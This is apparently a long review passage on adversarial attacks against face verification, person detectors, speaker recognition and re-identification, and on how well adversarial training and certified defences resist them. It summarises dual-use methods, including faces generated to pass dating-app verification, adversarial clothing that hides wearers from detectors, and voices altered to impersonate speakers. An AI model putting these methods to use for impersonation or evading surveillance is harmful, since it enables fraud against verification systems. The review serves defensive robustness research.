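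Kim and colleagues also derive a rule for how high a threshold the attack can reach. If $k$ reference faces span a random part of a feature space with $d$ dimensions, the best face available to the attacker has an average similarity to the victim of about

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 100 reference faces and 512 dimensions, the rule gives 0.44. All four strict thresholds of the adversarially trained networks are above 0.44, while the certified network's, at 0.231, is well below it, so the rule appears to predict the results. But it assumes that feature vectors point evenly in all directions, and it evidently fails when they are crowded together. At the relaxed threshold of 0.785, the rule would require about 315 faces against TRADES with ArcFace, yet the transfer attack with 100 succeeded 47% to 83% of the time.

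A prototype network gives a further check. Kim and colleagues trained it from scratch to pull photographs of the same person closer together, which allowed a threshold of about 0.3 instead of the usual 0.2. It had no adversarial training. The query-based attack produced matches on 2.50% to 15.52% of attempts, compared with at least 98.55% on an ordinary network of the same architecture. (These figures count any match, whether or not the generated face has the chosen attribute.)

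So this attack can have a low success rate even without adversarial training. But the prototype doesn't show the effect of the threshold alone, because the new training also changed the features. According to the rule, 100 faces should reach an average similarity of 0.44, enough to pass a threshold of 0.3, yet the attack usually failed. Something other than the threshold must have helped stop it, perhaps the kind of mismatch between networks that Kim and colleagues suspect in the adversarially trained ones.

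### What a certificate guarantees

The certified network comes from Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*. Earlier certificates were for classifiers and relied on the scores of a fixed list of classes, which a verification system doesn't have. Paik and colleagues instead require the network to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that the feature vector can never move further than the image does:

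$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

Simple geometry turns this into a guarantee about angles. Suppose a pair of photographs has an angle $\theta$ between its feature vectors, and the system accepts pairs up to an angle $\theta_\tau$. A change of size $r$ can turn a feature vector of length $\|F(x)\|$ by at most $\arcsin(r/\|F(x)\|)$. If the angle to the threshold is less than 90°, the decision cannot change as long as

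$$r<\|F(x)\|\,\sin|\theta_\tau-\theta|$$

When the feature vectors of two unrelated faces are at 90° to each other and the similarity threshold is 0.231, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.231 times the length of the feature vector. No attack within this radius can succeed, however long it runs, whereas adversarial training gives no such guarantee.

The radius may be too small to matter, though. Paik and colleagues found that a 1-Lipschitz training method produced very small radii on typical face networks, and they developed a different training method to enlarge them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these guarantees, explains that a network with small margins can be certifiable without being robust, and that there may be no way to prove a network is hard to fool even when it is.

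In the retest by Kim and colleagues, attacks on a certified network had a success rate of up to 91%. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only small changes. The ZOO attack made large changes, and the generated faces aren't altered versions of any starting photograph, so there is no small $\delta$ for the guarantee to cover. The same limit applies to eyeglass frames and masks.

The certified network has a different architecture and was trained on MS1MV3, a much larger set of photographs than CASIA-WebFace. These differences may explain some of its higher TAR, and perhaps some of its similarity to the attacker's network, so the comparison does not show that certified training is worse than adversarial training in general.

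### From image files to cameras

All of these attacks are digital. ZOO changes pixels in a file, and nobody printed or wore the generated faces. The results therefore don't measure how vulnerable the models remain to frames or masks, and physical success rates could be higher or lower than the digital ones. A printed object changes less of the image than a generated face does, but it can make much larger local changes than PGD or TRADES training normally includes.

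Some digital attacks use a manipulated image that never has to be captured by a camera. Kim and colleagues generated faces from their own selfies and uploaded them as profile pictures to the dating services Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then passed the live check with their real faces and received verification badges, although the profiles showed people who differed from them in attributes such as gender. The camera recorded an ordinary face, and the attack was in the reference picture. An impersonator at a border gate or door camera that uses a securely enrolled photograph would instead have to change what the camera records.

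Simulation can bring tests closer to that situation. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) reconstructs a three-dimensional face from one photograph, attaches a patch to it and varies the viewpoint and lighting. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes newer physical attacks than flat stickers, including 3D-printed textured surfaces applied directly to the face and masks whose style an algorithm optimises for impersonation. Testing the RobFR networks against such objects would be informative if the tests also reported the TAR, ideally with genuine users wearing plain versions of the same objects.

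RobFR's networks date from 2020, and networks trained with current methods might well accept more genuine users. Recent face research also explores other defences, such as Kilany and Mahfouz's work, which focuses on detecting and removing adversarial changes before they reach the network.

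## Adversarial clothing worn in front of an adversarially trained detector

Almost all the tests of adversarially trained networks so far used attacks that existed only on a computer. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had adversarial shirts and trousers made and filmed people wearing them. One of the networks they tried to fool was adversarially trained.

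The network detects people but does not identify them. It draws a box around each person in a picture and gives the box a confidence score. It has no list of names, enrolled photographs or false accept rate, so attack success rates against it don't carry over to face recognition. Clothing also leaves the face uncovered, and nothing in detection corresponds to impersonation. Hiding from a detector does resemble dodging, and a camera system that never finds a person usually can't identify them. The more general findings may carry over. They cover whether a pattern optimised against an adversarially trained network survives printing and movement, and how much it matters which network the attacker had when designing it.

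### The detector and the clothes

The main target is Faster R-CNN, a common detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. The adversarially trained version comes from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). They built it on a feature-extracting network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole detector adversarially on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using faint changes to the pictures ($\epsilon=4$). So the detector never saw a patch or an adversarial garment in training.

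Zhang and colleagues designed the clothes with a simulation from *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023). The simulation renders a three-dimensional figure in a shirt and trousers from many angles against background photographs, and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's confidence. The earlier work allowed only camouflage patterns, a restriction Zhang and colleagues dropped. They also shifted the pattern slightly on the garment during optimisation, so that tailoring errors and different body shapes would weaken it less.

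The researchers made four sets of clothes. They optimised one set against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector and one against a detector with feature norm clipping (FNC), which caps the size of the network's internal features because patches tend to produce unusually large ones. They optimised the fourth, shared set against all three detectors at once.

Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera, and the team took evenly spaced frames from the videos. The attack succeeds on a frame if the detector returns no person box that has a confidence above 0.5 and matches the person's true position. A box matches if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above 0.5:

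$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

All the published success rates are multiples of 1/128, so the team probably used 128 frames per set of clothes.

### How often the clothes worked

| Clothes optimised against | Undefended detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 96.09% | 5.47% |
| Detector with FNC | 78.12% | 7.81% |
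| Adversarially trained detector | 67.97% | 76.56% |
| All three | 96.09% | 64.84% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate of the first set, which was optimised against the undefended detector, from 96.09% to 5.47%. But clothes optimised against the trained detector succeed on 76.56% of frames. The shared set is about a third less successful against the trained detector than against the undefended one, although its wearer doesn't need to know which of the three detectors is in use.

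The attack therefore still succeeds about 5% of the time when the clothes were designed without the trained detector, and about 77% of the time when the attacker had it. A difference this large can't plausibly be due to chance, even with only two actors and frames from the same few videos. Ordinary detection failures can't explain it either, because the trained detector found people in the clothes designed without it on about 95% of frames, so it probably misses few people in ordinary clothes at this distance.

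Clothes optimised against the undefended detector rarely fool the trained one, but clothes optimised against the trained detector still fool the undefended one on two thirds of frames. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason. Patterns optimised against a trained detector had much higher contrast than ordinary image areas at every level of detail measured, including the coarsest, where a patch optimised against an ordinary detector did not stand out. Training seems to force the attacker to use a stronger pattern, which may well work on both detectors.

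The IoU threshold may inflate the success rates. A detector that draws a box far too large around someone has still detected them, but the attack can count as a success because the box's IoU is below 0.5. In simulations by Hu, Chu and colleagues, the older AdvTexture pattern succeeded against an undefended Faster R-CNN on 99.98% of images at a threshold of 0.5 but on only 1.44% at 0.01. Their own camouflage pattern, AdvCaT, succeeded on 99.52% at 0.5 and 95.18% at 0.01. The clothes in the trial come from the same simulation as AdvCaT, which is some reason to expect that the detector missed the wearers altogether, but the trial used only the 0.5 threshold.

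### The same patterns in simulation

Zhang and colleagues also tested the patterns on rendered figures, using average precision (AP) instead of a success rate. To compute it, one sorts all the detector's boxes from most to least confident and goes down the list. At each point, precision $p$ is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of people found so far. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

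$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Papers usually multiply average precision (AP) by 100, so a detector that finds three of four people and draws no false boxes scores 75. A low AP means the attack worked.

| Pattern on the clothes | Undefended detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 88.52 | 93.72 |
| Optimised against undefended detector | 0.03 | 62.65 |
| Optimised against detector with FNC | 1.94 | 69.12 |
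| Optimised against trained detector | 4.40 | 5.97 |
| Optimised against all three | 0.19 | 11.08 |

The adversarially trained detector had an AP of 62.65 against clothes optimised on the undefended detector and 5.97 against clothes optimised on itself. These scores cannot be converted into success rates, because AP also counts low-confidence boxes and penalises false ones, but they follow the same pattern as the physical trial. The team repeated the simulation, though not the trial, with FCOS, a single-stage detector. Adversarially trained FCOS scored 91.56 with random colours and 5.24 with a pattern optimised against it.

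With random colours, the adversarially trained detector does slightly better than the undefended one, so training caused no loss on this narrow task. On COCO's 80 object categories, however, Li, Chen and Hu report that training lowered the AP of the version with a ResNet-50 feature extractor from 62.2 to 49.3 without an attack, and raised it from 0.1 to 25.5 under a 20-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=4$.

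The adversarially trained detector's score also falls less when the attacker's pattern is restricted. AdvTexture must repeat like wallpaper, and AdvCaT can use only four camouflage colours. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues optimised these patterns against an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, it scored 29.08 against AdvTexture and 39.59 against AdvCaT. The unrestricted pattern had reduced the score to 5.97, so an attacker who wants to look normal has to accept a much less effective pattern.

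### An attacker without the weights

The trial doesn't cover an attacker who knows that the detector is adversarially trained but does not have its weights, a case that falls between the two main results. Such an attacker could optimise the clothes on a different trained detector.

Faint digital changes transfer well between adversarially trained detectors. Li, Chen and Hu computed such changes on their trained Faster R-CNN and applied them to a trained FCOS with the same type of feature extractor. The average precision (AP) of FCOS fell from 46.6 to 29.3, nearly as low as with changes computed on FCOS itself (25.2).

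Patches seem to transfer less well. Li and colleagues tested patches on three detectors trained with PBCAT, their method that combines small adversarial squares with faint changes. Patches optimised against a different detector left scores of 59.9 to 83.1, while those optimised against the detector itself left scores of 56.3 to 77.6. Clothing could behave like either, so this attacker's success rate might be between 5% and 77%. This uncertainty matters little for the detector in the trial, because its weights are public and an attacker can optimise against it directly.

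### Eight other defences

The trial also included eight defences that don't retrain the detector adversarially. Most search the image for suspicious areas and remove or dampen them. The table gives success rates for the clothes optimised against the undefended detector and for the shared set.

| Defence | Method | Undefended set | Shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint changes | 5.47% | 64.84% |
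| IDBD | Filters areas with dense, irregular detail | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| LGS | Dampens areas with sharp colour changes | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame around the picture | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | Finds irregular areas and paints over them | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | Clips unusual features in suspect areas | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| FNC | Clips large features everywhere | 95.31% | 98.44% |
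| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |

Adversarial training did best against both sets and against the clothes optimised on FNC. Its 5-point lead over IDBD on the shared set is more impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues optimised that set directly against the adversarially trained detector and against only one of the other eight defences. But the lead is about six frames, so the order of the top two is uncertain. In simulation, Jedi scored highest against the shared set.

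Each of the four sets of clothes has exactly the same success rate against a detector defended by SAC or NAPGuard as against the undefended detector. Both methods learned to recognise patches, and they apparently don't detect a full outfit as one.

The adversarially trained detector ranked only seventh of nine defences against clothes optimised to fool it. This is weak evidence against it, because the other eight faced clothes designed for a different defence. FNC, the only other defence with its own set of clothes, failed on 99.22% of frames.

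### Viewing angle

The success rates in the trial are averages over a full turn, but they differ greatly between front and side views. With the shared set, Zhang and colleagues found that most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern is visible from that angle. When the wearer faced the camera directly, the clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, including adversarial training. A detector whose camera faces people as they walk down a corridor would therefore do worse than the 64.84% average suggests.

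Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, had already found the same effect on an undefended detector. Their clothes fooled it almost every time from the front and back but less often from the side. Larger garments also worked more often. Averaged over several confidence thresholds, a skirt succeeded 28.7% of the time, a T-shirt 77.1% and a dress 89.3%.

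### Distance

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the turning test at several distances, the success rate of the shared set of adversarial clothes declined with distance for every defence except Jedi and adversarial training. One might expect a decline, because the pattern shrinks and blurs further from the camera, but the adversarially trained detector did worse as the wearer moved away. The success rate was at least 20% against every defence at every distance.

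The team attributes this to the trained detector's weakness on small objects. The COCO results of Li, Chen and Hu are consistent with that explanation. Without an attack, training lowered a stricter version of AP from 52.6 to 40.7 for large objects (23%) and from 24.3 to 15.0 for small ones (38%). Under attack, the trained detector scored 22.2 on large objects and 5.6 on small ones.

Some of the failures at long range may therefore have little to do with the pattern. Filming the actors in ordinary clothes at each distance would show how many people the detector misses anyway. The trained detector detected most people wearing the first set of clothes, but that reassuring result applies only at 4 metres.

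### Patch size

Zhang and colleagues turned to clothing because of an earlier experiment with patches. They used FNC, whose method doesn't depend on the size of the patch, and placed a square patch on each person in a set of street photographs. The side of the square was

$$l=0.2\,\kappa\,d$$

where $d$ is the diagonal of the person's box and $\kappa$ the relative size. The usual setting is $\kappa=1$, and the team increased it to 1.5.

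For a person whose box measures 100 by 240 pixels, the diagonal is 260 pixels. The "1.5 times" enlargement lengthens each side of the patch from 52 to 78 pixels, which makes its area 2.25 times as large and raises its share of the box from 11% to 25%.

At the usual size, the detector with FNC scored at least 53.01 AP against every patch tested, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. It stayed above 60 AP against patches optimised against the undefended detector, even when they were enlarged. Patches optimised against FNC rapidly became more effective as their size increased, and at $\kappa=1.5$ the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. All patches had a resolution of 300 by 300 pixels, so the larger ones contained no extra detail.

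The FNC result resembles the patch tests on DOA face networks, where protection collapsed as the patch grew towards 25% of the image, although FNC is not adversarial training. Zhang, Chang and colleagues directly tested three adversarially trained detectors, attacking them with an ordinary patch and with a larger one that bends with a T-shirt. They optimised both patches against the detector.

| Trained detector | No attack | Ordinary patch | Larger T-shirt patch |
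|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 |
| FCOS | 93.87 | 30.54 | 7.17 |
| YOLOv8 | 66.25 | 38.32 | 43.50 |

Faster R-CNN and FCOS did much worse against the larger patch, while YOLOv8 did slightly better. The bending may account for part of the difference, since it changes how the pattern looks as well as where it is. Even without an attack, YOLOv8 found far fewer people than the other two, so its performance had less room to fall. Size seems to matter a lot for adversarially trained detectors too, though apparently not for every design.

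### Training with patches as well

The detector in the trial had trained only on faint changes. On Faster R-CNN, PBCAT raised AP under AdvCaT from 39.6 to 56.4. Li and colleagues also tried both kinds of training on FCOS and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. They optimised every attack in the table against the detector it was used on.

| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
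| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Faint changes | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Faint changes | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

A result for one trained detector is a poor guide to how another will perform. PBCAT does best in every column for both detectors, but its scores against clothing range from 16.8 to 56.8. Training on faint changes alone has inconsistent effects. It gave DN-DETR no protection against clothing and made FCOS considerably more vulnerable to the patch, much as it had made face networks more vulnerable to small patches.

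Zhang, Chang and colleagues keep the detector that was adversarially trained on faint changes, but blur the high-contrast areas of each picture before running it to detect people. The blurring targets the strong patterns that attackers need to fool a detector trained this way. Under attacks designed with knowledge of both defences, Faster R-CNN scored 70.08 against AdvTexture and 54.64 against AdvCaT, compared with 29.08 and 39.59 for adversarial training alone.

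Both teams tested their methods on video, but used only existing footage of clothes that earlier researchers had optimised without these defences in mind. Li and colleagues report that their detector found the wearer in most frames. The detector trained on faint changes had also passed this kind of test, but clothes then optimised against it hid the wearer in most frames. The videos are therefore weak evidence that PBCAT or the blurring method would stop a determined attacker. Neither team tested the unrestricted pattern from the trial, which was the most damaging in simulation.

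Research on patches gives some idea of what new clothes might do. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a YOLOv10 detector on patches, optimised new patches against it and repeated the cycle. The detectors improved over the rounds, but each new generation of patches still reduced their performance more than a plain grey patch did.

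Clothing attacks have also become stronger. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success rates above 90% at most viewing angles in physical tests, while AdvCaT's success rate varied widely with the angle. Tests of defences have been slower to include clothing. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, leaves attacks printed on clothes to future work.

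## Speaker recognition and person re-identification

A bank can identify a caller by voice, and the operator of a camera network can search for a person by their clothes and build. In both tasks, adversarial training helps against the kind of digital attack used in training, but such attacks still succeed about half the time. Its effect on attacks that use printed clothing or sound played aloud is unknown, because the physical trials described below all used models without adversarial training.

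### How a speaker network scores a recording

A speaker recognition system first cuts a recording into short frames and computes features for each one, such as the energy in different frequency bands. A neural network then turns the frames into a single feature vector. In *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that processes the frames with convolutional layers, takes a weighted mean and standard deviation over the whole recording, and maps the result to a vector of fixed length, so the system can compare recordings of different lengths.

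As in face verification, the system scores two recordings by the cosine similarity of their vectors and accepts them as coming from the same speaker if the score reaches a threshold.

Speaker systems also perform open-set identification, in which the system picks the enrolled speaker with the highest score but rejects the recording if that score is below a threshold. In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found impersonation harder here than in closed-set identification, because the target speaker's score has to exceed both the other speakers' scores and the threshold.

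### Between the loudspeaker and the microphone

Sample values in an audio file run from −1 to 1, and a common bound for digital attacks is $\epsilon=0.002$. Playing and recording the altered voice distorts the attack in three ways. The equipment amplifies some frequencies and weakens others, the room adds echoes, and background sounds mix in. If $x'$ is the altered voice, the recording is roughly

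$$y=r\otimes h\otimes x'+n$$

Here $h$ describes the equipment, $n$ is the background noise, and $r$ is the room impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up from a very short click played in the room. The operator $\otimes$ is convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of the sound.

An attacker can prepare for these distortions much as EOT does for images. At each step, the algorithm in *AS2T* draws random rooms and noise, applies them to the altered voice and averages the loss. It leaves out distortion from the equipment, which turned out to have little effect. The resulting voices stayed effective across different devices, rooms and noise levels. However, Chen and colleagues call this evaluation "simulated", so trials that describe actual playback are clearer evidence.

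### Impersonation over the air

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduced FakeBob, an attack that estimates the gradient using only the scores a system returns. In a real room, the researchers played the altered voices through a portable loudspeaker to a phone one metre away. Against two open-source systems, impersonation succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the system and the task. Both systems use older statistical models of the voice instead of neural networks. One of them also rejected more than 60% of genuine voices in verification and open-set identification, so it was hardly usable even without an attack.

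The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure service, which returned no scores. They made 100 altered voices using one of the open-source systems, and 26 of them fooled Azure when sent as files. Of those, 70% worked again when played back, so the success rate for all 100 voices would be closer to 18%.

Distance weakened the attack considerably. The table gives results for open-set identification with one of the open-source systems.

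| Distance | Impersonation | Genuine voices rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| 2 m | 70% | 5% |
| 4 m | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 10% | 32% |

Background noise had a similar effect. With white noise at 60 decibels, impersonation succeeded 57% of the time and the system rejected 30% of genuine voices. At 75 decibels, impersonation almost never worked, but the system also rejected 97% of genuine voices. A low attack success rate in a noisy room is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure.

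Voices played aloud needed much larger changes than the digital ones. The team raised $\epsilon$ from 0.002 to 0.05, which left the original speech only about 4 to 10 times as powerful as the added noise. In a listening test, 85% of participants heard noise in voices made with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 that remained effective after playback, compared with 11% for unaltered voices.

### Live speakers and deep networks

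Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep network while the attacker was speaking. A laptop near the attacker played only the adversarial sound, and a microphone 1.7 metres away recorded both. The attackers had the network's weights and had measured the meeting room's acoustics. When two male volunteers impersonated each other, the attack succeeded on all the test sentences. It never succeeded without added sound or with random noise of the same maximum size, which shows that the pattern of the sound mattered. The trial had only three volunteers in one room, so the 100% rate may not hold elsewhere.

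The largest set of recordings comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AdvSV*. They attacked four deep verification networks, playing the altered voices through three loudspeakers and recording them on three phones, in every combination. The table gives the range of impersonation rates across the nine device combinations, for attacks optimised on the target network and for transfer attacks optimised on the other three.

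| Target | Own weights, file | Own weights, played | Transfer, file | Transfer, played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 98.9% | 17.2–31.9% | 86.0% | 67.9–84.1% |
| ECAPA | 100% | 99.7–100% | 62.3% | 45.8–54.3% |
| ResNet | 100% | 99.6–100% | 62.5% | 49.7–58.2% |
| XVec | 100% | 98.7–100% | 79.5% | 55.5–71.9% |

Playback barely reduced the attacks' effectiveness against three of the networks when the attacker had the weights. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the phone was 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio.

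RawNet is an exception. Attacks optimised on RawNet mostly failed after playback, while attacks made without its weights mostly worked. Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the limit of 20 PGD steps, which was too few for this network. The transfer attacks were optimised until they fooled all three of the other networks, so they probably produced stronger adversarial voices. A physical test with full access to a model can therefore overstate its safety if the attacker stops optimising as soon as the audio file fools the model.

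### What adversarial training does for voices

None of these trials used an adversarially trained network. The detailed evidence on adversarial training comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They trained AudioNet, a fairly small convolutional network, to identify 251 speakers from 25,652 recordings, and tested it on 2,887 other recordings. For adversarial training, they ran 10 steps of PGD on each batch.

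The table gives the share of recordings identified correctly. PGD had a bound of 0.002. CW2 has no fixed bound but searches for the smallest change that works. Kenansville splits a voice into components and rebuilds it without some of them. The last column adds FeCo, a transformation of the input features.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and FeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
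| None | 99.06% | 95.67% | 97.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 58.19% | 93.65% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.83% | 85.50% |
| FakeBob | 0.35% | 85.63% | 98.08% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.03% | 39.94% |
| CW2 | 0% | 0% | 96.0% |

After adversarial training, the network misidentifies 46.17% of recordings under a 100-step PGD attack, down from 100%. This includes the 4.33% that it misidentifies without an attack. These figures cover dodging, whereas the physical voice trials tested impersonation.

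Adversarial training gave no protection against the Kenansville attack. As with eyeglass frames, the protection didn't extend to an attack that works differently from the one used in training. When Chen and colleagues also included Kenansville in the training, the network became no more robust to it and did significantly worse on ordinary voices.

CW2 also fooled the adversarially trained network on every recording, but it had to add louder noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the added noise, fell from 55.87 to 36.96 decibels. The noise therefore had about 80 times as much power as before, but only about one five-thousandth of the power of the speech.

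### Input transformations and stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues tested 22 ways of transforming the input to remove an attack, such as smoothing the waveform, adding noise or compressing the audio. They first tried them on an older statistical system without adversarial training. Many helped when the attacker ignored them, but most stopped working against adaptive attacks, which take the transformation into account. With one form of AAC compression, accuracy against the CW2 attack was 70 percentage points lower when the attack was adaptive.

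Combining a transformation with adversarial training sometimes made the speaker recognition network less robust. Adding average smoothing, median smoothing or downsampling lowered accuracy against 100 steps of PGD from 53.83% with adversarial training alone to between 43% and 44%. Rounding the audio samples raised accuracy to 64.08%, but made the network more vulnerable to the FakeBob attack.

FeCo, which the team designed, worked best. It groups a recording's frames by similar features and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording gives slightly different results each time. An attacker therefore has to find a change that works across many random groupings. The standard way to find one is to average the gradient over several groupings, as EOT does.

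The main test averaged over 50 groupings. The team then attacked a random sample of 1,000 recordings with up to 300 groupings and a range of step sizes. Accuracy levelled off at 60.62% with FeCo and 47.0% with adversarial training alone, leaving a residual vulnerability of about 39% and 53% respectively. FeCo's lead shrank from 32 points to 14, so most of its apparent advantage came from the main test using too few groupings or badly sized steps. FeCo does increase the computation an attacker needs, from 100 passes through the network per recording to 27,500.

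### From audio files to loudspeakers

Chen and colleagues fed all the attacks to the network as files and left over-the-air tests to future work. They argue that digital attacks are the more important test because playback weakens an attack by distorting it. This is true if both attackers may make the same changes, but a physical attacker, though restricted by the room, doesn't have to keep the changes faint. The adversarial training covered changes of at most 0.002, while the FakeBob trial and the trial by Zhang and colleagues both used a bound of 0.05, 25 times as large.

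The CW2 results suggest that this extra freedom matters. A stronger version of CW2 succeeded on nearly all recordings even against adversarial training with FeCo, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.61 decibels. The voices in the main FakeBob trial had ratios of 6.1 to 9.8 decibels, so they contained considerably more noise than the digital attack needed to defeat the best-defended network. Playback would presumably destroy part of such an attack, and the experiments used different models and recordings. Even so, the residual vulnerability of 53% at $\epsilon=0.002$ can't be treated as an upper limit for attacks through a loudspeaker.

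### Matching a person across cameras

Person re-identification means finding images of the same person taken by different cameras. The system receives a query image and a gallery of images from other cameras, turns each into a feature vector, and sorts the gallery by similarity to the query. The people are usually not in the training data. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the most similar gallery image shows the right person:

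$$\text{rank-1}=\frac{\text{queries whose top result shows the same person}}{\text{all queries}}$$

If the system ranks the right person first for 88 of 100 queries, its rank-1 accuracy is 88%. The measure needs no threshold, but it depends on the gallery's size, because a larger gallery contains more people who might look similar. It also counts a query as a failure if the right person comes second, even though an operator looking through the results would probably notice them.

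In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) printed patterns on clothes to defeat this matching. Wearing the same print in front of every camera should normally make a person easier to match, but a print looks different from different positions, and the attack amplifies these differences. If $x^{o}$ and $x^{+}$ are images of the wearer from one camera, $x^{-}$ is an image from another camera and $f$ is the similarity score, the basic objective is

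$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x^{o}_{\delta},x^{-}_{\delta})-\beta f(x^{o}_{\delta},x^{+}_{\delta})\big]$$

where the subscript marks images that carry the pattern $\delta$. The first term makes the wearer look different to different cameras. The second keeps images from the same camera similar, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The attacker has the network's weights and photographs of the wearer from each camera position. The optimisation also varies brightness and blur, favours smooth patterns and avoids colours that don't print well.

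In a trial by Wang and colleagues, five people wore printed patterns at 14 positions, roughly 5 to 10 metres from the cameras. The team reports that rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1%, but the first figure is the network's accuracy on the team's own collection of 30 people, not the trial's baseline. At every position, the reported accuracy and the reported drop add up to 100%, which implies that the system matched the five wearers every time without the pattern. The accuracies at the 14 positions average 25.7%, not 27.1%. Accuracy in the trial therefore fell from 100% to about 26%, which is larger than the headline drop.

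The sample is small, with only five wearers. The team ran 100 queries at each position, but every accuracy is a multiple of 20%, as one would expect if each wearer either always matched or never matched. Accuracy ranged from 0% at four positions to 80% at one, and the team thinks the cameras captured the pattern less clearly from some of the more distant or oblique positions.

In the digital version of the test, the same network's accuracy fell to 4.2% on images that the team hadn't used to design the patterns. Printing and real cameras evidently made the attack less effective. In a separate trial with another network, the wearer passed as a chosen other person in 47.1% of queries.

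Both networks were undefended, and Wang and colleagues tested no defence.

### Adversarial training for re-identification

An attacker can't fool a re-identification model simply by raising a classification loss, because the person in the query image isn't one of the classes the network was trained on. The usual digital attacks change the distances between feature vectors instead. Metric-IFGSM moves the query's features away from those of other images of the same person. The self-metric attack (SMA) needs no other images, because it moves the altered query's features away from those of the original query.

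Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, compared several defences on Market1501, a public dataset of images of 1,501 pedestrians. They also introduced their own colour-focused attack, LTA. Their attacks changed each pixel value by at most 5 levels. The table gives rank-1 accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | Metric-IFGSM | SMA | LTA |
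|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training | 86.4% | 46.8% | 48.3% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial training and resizing | 86.3% | 60.6% | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| Joint defence | 90.6% | 66.9% | 86.5% | 73.5% |

The adversarial training, which follows a method by Bai and colleagues, more than triples accuracy under the Metric-IFGSM attack, but 53.2% of queries still fail. Without an attack, 13.6% fail.

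Two features of this training make the result hard to generalise. Gong and colleagues generated the altered images once, using a network that had already finished training, whereas the standard method generates new ones for each batch. The defended network may therefore learn to resist only attacks that exploit the old network's weaknesses. They also trained a separate model for each attack, so every figure in that row is for a model facing the attack it was trained against. A real operator would have to choose one model without knowing which attack to expect.

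GOAT, a method by Bouniot and colleagues, creates new altered images during training. In a test by Gong and colleagues, it raised rank-1 accuracy under an attack called DMR from 19.8% to 67.8%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 88.4% to 87.5%. But this was a transfer attack, computed on a different network. An adaptive attack, designed against the defended network, would probably have reduced accuracy below 67.8%.

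GOAT may also reduce accuracy when the cameras change. A model trained with GOAT on Market1501 had a rank-1 accuracy of 23.6% on DukeMTMC, whose images come from other cameras, compared with 36.1% for a model trained the ordinary way. When the models were trained on DukeMTMC and tested on Market1501, the GOAT model did slightly better.

The joint defence does best in the comparison, but it isn't adversarial training. It mixes greyscale and sketch-like versions of the photographs into ordinary training, then shrinks and enlarges each query several times before matching it. Much of the protection comes from the resizing. In a separate experiment, adding it to the altered training raised accuracy under LTA from 25.2% to 66.2%. Gong and colleagues argue that randomly varying the sizes would protect the system from an attacker who knew about the resizing, but they give no results for such an attacker.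 The voice experiments are a reason for caution, because most of the input transformations tested in them failed once the attacker took them into account.

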